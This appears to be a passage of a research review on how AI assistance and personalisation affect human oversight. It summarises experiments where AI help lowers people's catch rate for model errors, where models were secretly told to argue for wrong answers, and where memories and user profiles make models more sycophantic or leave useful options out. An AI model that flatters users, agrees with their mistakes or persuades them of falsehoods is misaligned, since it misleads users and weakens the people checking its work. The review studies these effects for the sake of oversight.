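If tailoring raises *s* from 30% to 40% both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, joint accuracy rises from 73% to 74% and the catch rate falls from 49% to 42%. The catch rate would fall less if people became more willing to accept good advice but stayed wary of bad advice.

An experiment without tailoring gives some reason to doubt that people would stay wary. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions followed the correct ones more often than the wrong ones. Adding explanations made people rely on the AI more, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve. Tailored explanations might work differently, for example if they helped a particular person notice a mistake.

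Neither of the 2026 advice trials shows whether tailoring explanations to how people think helps or weakens oversight, because neither matched explanations to cognitive style or included advice known to be wrong. A suitable trial would measure people's cognitive style, then randomly give them matched, mismatched or ordinary explanations of both right and wrong answers. All three types of explanation would have to contain the same information, because otherwise any benefit might come from better information rather than from the matching.

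Such a trial needs the ordinary explanations. In two studies of donation appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that messages personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised messages did better than generic ones in only one of the two studies. If a trial compared only matched and mismatched explanations, researchers could mistake the harm of a bad match for the benefit of a good one.

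## Experiments in which people judge AI outputs with AI help

A person who oversees one AI may use another to help check its outputs. The experiments on this kind of work give everyone in a group the same help, so they do not test tailoring. They measure how many of an AI's errors people catch with untailored help, which is the baseline for judging a tailored assistant.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two working alone. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of the analysis, working together is more likely to help when the person is better at the task than the AI, or when the AI does only part of the task. In the newer experiments, the AI usually matches or outperforms the people overall, so working together is less likely to help.

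### Similar accuracy, fewer errors caught

Shi and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items. The workers decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. For each item, three people answered without help, three with one kind of help, and three with another kind. The most common answer in each group of three counted as that group's answer.

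- With "candidate answers", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. They appeared in random order, with no sign of which one the model favoured.
- With "subtasks", Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

In the table, the last column follows from the other figures that Shi and colleagues report.

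| | All items | Items the model got wrong (catch rate) | Items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | about 76% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 84% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | about 78% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 89% |

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items and Gemini on about 63%, so only groups given subtasks did slightly better than their own model. For every 1,000 items, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. Unaided groups judged about 127 of these correctly, and groups with candidate answers about 71, which is 56 fewer. The total barely changed because candidate answers also added about 48 correct judgements on items that Sonnet got right.

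Shi and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for AI. If people responded the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, candidate answers would raise joint accuracy by about 5 points, but the catch rate would still fall by 16 points.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational. They ran the three conditions as separate studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the results cannot show which kind is better.

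Shi and colleagues classed the model as right or wrong on each item by the answer it gave on its own, which was not always the advice people saw. On one set of factual questions, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when helping, and candidate answers lowered accuracy there by 26 points. But that set does not explain the whole result. When the researchers weighted all eight sets of tasks equally, individual accuracy on items the model got wrong still fell by 13 points with candidate answers and by 11 with subtasks.

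A trial of tailoring should therefore include a group that gets no help. If tailoring the candidate answers raised the catch rate from 21% to 30%, people would catch more errors than with the standard version but still fewer than they did unaided.

### Unsafe robot plans

The robot tasks are the closest real counterpart to the invented reviewer's job. Unaided groups correctly judged 89.7% of unsafe detailed plans, compared with 81.2% for groups given candidate answers and 84.9% for groups given subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so both kinds of help seem to have made people more willing to approve plans in general.

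People had been especially useful on these plans. Where a task specified the robot's objects and actions, unaided groups refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that the groups accepted. Sonnet was better at avoiding needless refusals, accepting 15 safe tasks that the groups refused.

However, only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, and each judged about 175 tasks. The subtasks group had 43 people, who judged about 45 each. The unaided raters may have caught more unsafe plans because they had more practice, or because a few of them were unusually careful.

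### People who repeat the model's errors

The argument about shared blind spots depends on how much a person's errors overlap with the AI's, which Shi and colleagues measured. Unaided groups and the models had a correlation of 0.41 in which items they got right, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A human checker can therefore be more useful than a second model, even if the human is less accurate. On seven of the eight sets of tasks, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

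The formula for shared errors predicts a catch rate of about 35% when people are right 62.5% of the time, the model is right 65.3% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.41. This is close to the observed rate of 36.7%. If the errors were unrelated, the rate would have been 62.5%. For the aided groups, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.62 with Sonnet and 0.68 with Gemini. After a model had helped them, people shared its errors about as much as another model would.

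The reason for this is less clear. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people who chose a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time when judging deception, and 16% when judging chatbot replies. They did not know which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they were not simply following its ranking. The wrong answer may have come with a better argument, or people may have been inclined to choose it anyway. With subtasks, people often had little left to do. On questions about culture, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks itself.

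In one item, a trading agent buys shares after receiving insider tips and mentions the tips in its report to its manager. All three unaided raters correctly said the report was not deceptive. All three raters with candidate answers said it was deceptive after reading Sonnet's argument that the report tried to obscure the reason for the trade, though they were less confident than the unaided raters.

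Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them advice, though they did not test this. A company could tailor this to each reviewer. The assistant might ask for her verdict first on the types of plan where she has often caught errors, and show its answer immediately on the rest. This would protect her judgement where it is most useful without making her judge every plan unaided.

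### Evidence without a verdict

The form of help can make a large difference even when it isn't tailored to each person. Jain and colleagues had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The team showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people each.

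The comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on only about 60% of them.

- People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help.
- On sentences the fact-checker judged correctly, the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%.
- On sentences it got wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.
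- People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict did best when the fact-checker was right (86%), but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

The quotations were the only form of help that raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. Every user got the same version, so a tailored assistant should have to outperform this design rather than one that only gives a verdict.

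In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task, with unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rising from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences. This resembles the expertise reversal effect in teaching and gives a reason to adapt help to a reviewer's current skill. But Jain and colleagues compared groups over time and did not test an assistant that reduced its help as each person improved.

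### Two answers or a divided task

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier versions of the two kinds of help that Shi and colleagues used. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The main comparison covered 122 questions on which the model's confidence was low.

| | Individual answers | Majority of the group |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 28.4% | 35.2% |
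| People shown the AI's top two answers | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| People given subtasks | 26.3% | 29.5% |
| AI alone | 37.7% | 37.7% |

Seeing two answers helped individuals considerably, but most of the advantage disappeared under a majority vote. Accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the AI got right and by 5 on questions it got wrong, and only the 17-point gain was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. It shows that people gained little on the questions the AI got wrong, where they were most needed, but it is not evidence that the two answers made them worse at catching errors.

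The subtasks failed for a more basic reason. When the question was whether an AI was behaving deceptively, GPT-5-mini wrote subtasks about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none about the deception. With these subtasks, groups got none of the 17 deception questions right, compared with nine without help. On the other 105 questions, they got 36 right with subtasks and 34 without.

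Shi and colleagues later told their model to keep each subtask tied to the purpose of the check, and the collapse did not recur. In the main deception test, groups judged 48.0% of the messages correctly with subtasks and 46.9% without help. An assistant that tailors its explanations by leaving things out runs the same risk, so if it simplifies a robot plan for a reviewer who dislikes detail, it has to keep the step that makes the plan dangerous.

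### What people learn from feedback

A reviewer who uses the same assistant every day might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions on topics such as physics and probability. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had secretly told which answer to defend.

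In the third experiment, the model defended the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the right answer that the participant had been most confident in. The table shows how many people it talked out of that answer.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
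| People received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust a bad adviser when they got feedback. Without feedback, they found a model that had been wrong every time at least as persuasive as one that had always been right, and the 10-point difference between the two could be due to chance.

People showed some signs of noticing the false claims. In the earlier conversations without feedback, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it defended a true answer, but only 48% when it defended a false one. In the second experiment, which also gave no feedback, people rated the always-wrong model as making more errors than the always-right one. Yet the always-wrong model still persuaded 89% of them in the final conversation, compared with 90% for the always-right model. These signs come from exploratory analyses and need a direct test, but they suggest that people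 can doubt a claim without trusting its source less.

The first column of the table is more relevant to ordinary products, because a good assistant is usually right. Feedback made a reliable assistant's first error harder to catch. The share of people who gave up their correct answer was 29 percentage points higher with feedback than without, almost three standard errors. People had learned how often the assistant was right, but this did not help them recognise its error.

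A reviewer with a reliable assistant therefore needs to see the errors she has missed, ideally with the signs she could have noticed, rather than just get more feedback. An assistant could choose those examples from her record. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the persuasion strategy most associated with success, and that people with a high need for cognition were best at resisting persuasion. The finding on flattery is a reason for caution about assistants that adopt a warm manner to suit their users.

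### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

Most of these experiments ask people to choose an answer, but a reviewer who cannot tell whether a plan is safe should be able to say so and pass the plan to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this option with 3,132 people.

The researchers asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer. In the fourth experiment, some people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The shares of wrong answers below are what remains after subtracting the shares of right answers and declined questions.

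| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When people could ask the AI, they almost stopped declining to answer, and some also abandoned answers they would have got right. In another experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Payment made people consult the AI less often and resist it more, but with the AI they still gave more than twice as many wrong answers as people without it. In a further experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people without payment declined to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

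These figures do not estimate the harm from ordinary assistants, because the AI was designed to be wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is usually right. With a good assistant, declining less would often be sensible.

The finding suggests something else to measure when assistants are tailored. If the robot-plan reviewer used to refer one plan in ten to a colleague but stops after her assistant switches to flow charts, the charts may have helped her understand the plans, or they may only have removed her doubts. Measuring the share of planted errors she catches would help distinguish the two.

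### Choosing which cases people review

A company can also change which cases reach a person without changing the assistant's explanations. Jain and colleagues let their AI fact-checker decide whenever its confidence was above 62% and gave people the other 280 sentences. Dividing the work this way raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw the quotations.

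This result has been hard to repeat on other tasks. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone. In their data, people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, and on the deception tasks the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. The possible gain was larger in Shi and colleagues' study, where always choosing correctly between Sonnet and the unaided group would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But they tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and kinds of help, and even the best rule for choosing between the AI and people in each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better of the two throughout.

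Sorting by type of case looks more promising, at least in hindsight. On the questions about culture, people had to mark each of several statements true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one statement true, people were right in 96 of the 119 disagreements in which one side was right. When it marked exactly one true, Sonnet was right in 133 of 153 such disagreements. But these patterns may not carry over to new work. Shi and colleagues also tested a router with rules based on the patterns Xu and colleagues had found, and it did about one point worse than the AI alone.

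None of these experiments assigned cases according to what an individual reviewer was good at. To do that, a company would have to measure each reviewer's catch rate on each type of error, including errors that the AI makes with full confidence. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong verdict all five times the researchers asked. A rule that kept Sonnet's answer when it was consistent discarded 39 correct refusals by people. If the company sent its reviewers only the plans the AI was unsure about, they would never see those cases.

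## Personalised assistants in everyday use

Commercial chatbots adapt to what users have told them and to the style users choose. When researchers give a model the same question with and without this personal context, the context usually makes the model more likely to agree with the user, including when the user is wrong. The effect ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the model and how it receives the information.

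### What the products adapt to

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can also write custom instructions about what it should know and how it should respond. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says they can set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to "More", "Default" or "Less", and combine these settings with a choice of personality. The personalities added in late 2025 included Professional, Candid and Quirky, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

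Anthropic's assistant, Claude, stores notes on the user's role, projects, communication preferences and "working style", according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Memory is on by default for individual plans. But Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user allows it, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

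Neither company describes testing users' cognitive style. The closest feature is "working style", which Claude picks up from conversations and does not measure as a trait. A user who likes flow charts can ask for them, and the assistant may remember, but this tailors answers to a preference, and Massa and Mayer found that preferences are a poor guide to what helps people learn. Neither company describes adapting the assistant to how many mistakes a user catches.

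### How ratings can reward agreement

Developers train models partly on comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers. If people tend to pick the answer that agrees with them, training will reward agreement. The risk became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it made the model sycophantic.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this bias in three collections of human comparisons. They used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user.

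| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters acting as users) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users rating answers to their own questions) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (raters from five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers agreed with the user equally. Some of the gap is harmless, because users are often right and a good answer should then agree with them. The gap is more worrying when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In these cases, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Human ratings therefore do not always favour flattery, but in these cases they favoured it most in Chatbot Arena, the collection most like a product's own user ratings.

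Developers also use AI graders, which score answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and had a model write a rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on each rubric, and on an opposite version. Models trained on the original rubrics wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The rate was higher with the original rubric for all 20 values, but the difference was small, and randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions.

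Warmth may have a similar drawback. In a 2026 *Nature* article cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Lujain Ibrahim and two co-authors found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. That finding may not apply to ChatGPT's warmth setting, which OpenAI says changes the assistant's style but not its capabilities.

### The same question with and without personal context

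*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations from 38 US students, who took their everyday questions to a study chatbot for two weeks and asked 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

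| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

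The memory profiles were summaries of the same conversations, so they contained no extra facts about the students. But they came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain, Park and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the personal details. Even long conversations with no personal content made three of the models 5 to 15 points more sycophantic. The researchers could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots directly.

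Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these influences more carefully. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that a model might endorse too readily, and measured how often 14 models failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

| Context placed before the message | Change in wrongful agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 points |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
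| Profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 points |
| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| Long technical conversation alone | −1.5 points |

A profile therefore did harm mainly when it fitted the person asking. All 14 models became more agreeable with it, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Users' wording also mattered. Without a profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages that showed little openness to disagreement and 14% of those that showed a lot.

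*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. The researchers gave 18 models sets of stored memories followed by questions that called for an objective answer, and the median model failed on 97% of the sycophancy cases. But they had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. The result shows that almost any of these models can fail in this way, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

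Personal context can also affect what an assistant leaves out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, asked for advice on behalf of 50 invented people and listed the options that would be useful to each. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options without a personal profile and 34% with one. Profiles lowered accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics by at most 4.3%. The omissions are a particular problem for oversight because a user can examine a bad suggestion but may never think of a good one that is missing.

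Companies have released newer models since these tests, so the exact rates will have changed.

### Memories that lose the correction

Many memory systems keep only short notes from conversations and add them to later chats. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated chats in which a user expressed a plausible misconception, then asked a related question in a new chat. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

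| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

This probably happens because the notes record what the user said but omit the assistant's reply. Suppose the robot-plan reviewer once told her assistant that a robot can safely carry a hot pan past a child if it moves slowly, and the assistant explained why this was wrong. If the note records only that she considers slow movement safe, the assistant could approve such plans weeks later. Consistent with this explanation, the rate for Mem0 on the moral dilemmas fell from 42% to 7% when the simulated users admitted their mistake during the first chat.

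Notes can also improve answers. When the user's stored belief was right and the model had been wrong without it, notes from Mem0 led the model to the right answer in 87% of moral cases and 38% of scientific ones. When the model was given the full conversation instead, the figures were 72% and 40%, so the notes had no clear advantage on science.

### When personal context makes a model less agreeable

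Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found a case where a user profile made models more willing to question the user. They compared nine models' answers with and without a profile of the user's age, job, personality and other traits. A language model judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given quality.

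- On requests for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally supportive in 66% of pairs, but it accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 27%.
- On moral dilemmas from Reddit, personalised answers were also more supportive, but there was no consistent change in whom the models blamed.
- In debates, when the user disagreed with the model, the personalised answer was more open to the user's position in 73% of pairs.
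- On factual questions, personal information had no systematic effect on sycophancy.

Kelley and Riedl attribute the first result to the model's role. An adviser can use someone's traits to suggest that their real problem is different from the one they described, whereas a debating partner has more reason to be accommodating.

The result for moral dilemmas appears to contradict the large increases in the student study. The difference may arise because Kelley and Riedl assigned their descriptions to questions at random and did not tell the models how to use them. Their test therefore resembles the one with a different person's profile, which also made little difference. The students' profiles, by contrast, described real people and came with an instruction to personalise. An assistant can evidently disagree in a warm tone, but a user may still mistake its sympathy for agreement.

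### From the model's errors to the user's

A more agreeable model makes more errors for its user to catch, but these experiments do not measure whether users catch them. In an invented example, an assistant is wrong on 10 of every 100 yes-or-no items, and its user catches 5 of the 10 errors. Personalisation then adds 7 errors, all on items where the assistant now repeats the user's mistaken view.

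| | Without personalisation | With personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 10 | 17 |
| Errors she catches | 5 | 5 |
| Errors she misses | 5 | 12 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 29% |

She is as careful as before, but she catches a smaller share of the errors because she has no reason to doubt an answer she already believes. If the extra errors had been unrelated to her views and she had caught half of them, she would have missed 8.5 instead of 12. This is another case of the shared-blind-spot problem, caused here by tailoring.

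The calculation assumes that she knows her own view before she reads the answer. But a personalised answer might surprise her, or its references to her circumstances might make her suspicious. In the student study, participants compared political explanations written with and without their conversations as context. In 48% of pairs, they rated one version as closer to their own views than the other. However, they saw both versions side by side, while an ordinary user sees only one and cannot tell what her profile has changed.

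### Checking a familiar assistant

People might also check an assistant's work less as they get used to it. Ibrahim and colleagues point to emerging evidence that chatbot use and reliance are correlated, for example when people use chatbots for emotional support. Use may increase reliance, or people inclined to rely on a chatbot may use it more. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people have trouble using a model's success in one subject to predict how well it will do in another. Someone whose assistant has written hundreds of good emails may therefore trust it too much on a medical question.

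The evidence from observed behaviour comes from single sessions. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback on a reliable model made its first error harder to catch, but the result does not show what happens over months or whether personalisation adds to the effect.

Evidence from daily life is harder to interpret. People surveyed about how often they verify answers may not remember, or may describe what they think they ought to do. Chat logs record behaviour, but they miss any check made in a textbook, through a search engine or with a colleague. The two-week logs from Jain, Park and colleagues contain questions and answers, which is enough for testing models but not for measuring verification.

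A more informative study would randomly turn memory on or off for regular users and plant errors in the first week and again some months later. Some of the errors should agree with things the user has told the assistant, since personalisation is most likely to add such errors. A survey of the same people would show how closely their reported checking matches the errors they catch.

### Remedies for models and memories

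Bensal and colleagues tested three changes to Mem0, the memory system that most often led models to repeat users' mistakes. They also checked whether each change affected how well the model recalled facts from long conversations.

| Version of Mem0 | Switched to the user's wrong answer, moral dilemmas | Accuracy on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
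| Notes also draw on the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary of the conversation instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries removed more than two-thirds of the switches without hurting recall, though giving the model the full conversation was still better, at 6.1%. Bensal and colleagues warn that their summaries cannot resolve contradictions as they accumulate. Notes that drew on the assistant's replies often attributed its corrections to the user, which confused the record of what she believed.

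Wang and colleagues had models check, before answering, whether they needed the personal information. This removed most irrelevant personal references but was less effective against sycophancy. On a scale where 100 means no drift towards the user's preferences, GPT-5.4-mini scored 99.5 without personal context, 20 with it, and 48 when the check was added. The check raised the share of useful options it mentioned only from 39% to 45%, compared with 87% without personal context.

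The companies mostly offer users control over personalisation. ChatGPT can list the memories, chats or files that contributed to an answer, although OpenAI says the list may be incomplete. ChatGPT's users can also start a temporary chat without personalisation, and Claude's users can read, edit or pause its memory. These controls help a user who already suspects a problem, but she may learn that a memory influenced an answer and still not know whether the answer is wrong.

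Jain, Park and colleagues suggest that a system could detect sycophancy by comparing its answer with one produced without personal context, though they did not test this as a product feature. The robot-plan reviewer's assistant could judge each plan with and without her personal context and alert her whenever the verdicts differ. She would then see many of the errors that personalisation introduced, but not those the model makes either way.

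Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose withholding profiles from tasks that call for factual correction, but they did not test this either. A less drastic version would keep the reviewer's preference for charts in the profile and remove her opinions about robot safety. But removing opinions may not be enough. When Kelley and Riedl gave one model, Qwen 3, only demographic details about an opponent who disagreed with it, the model was more open to the opponent's position in 84% of comparisons. Giving it neutral text instead had no such effect.
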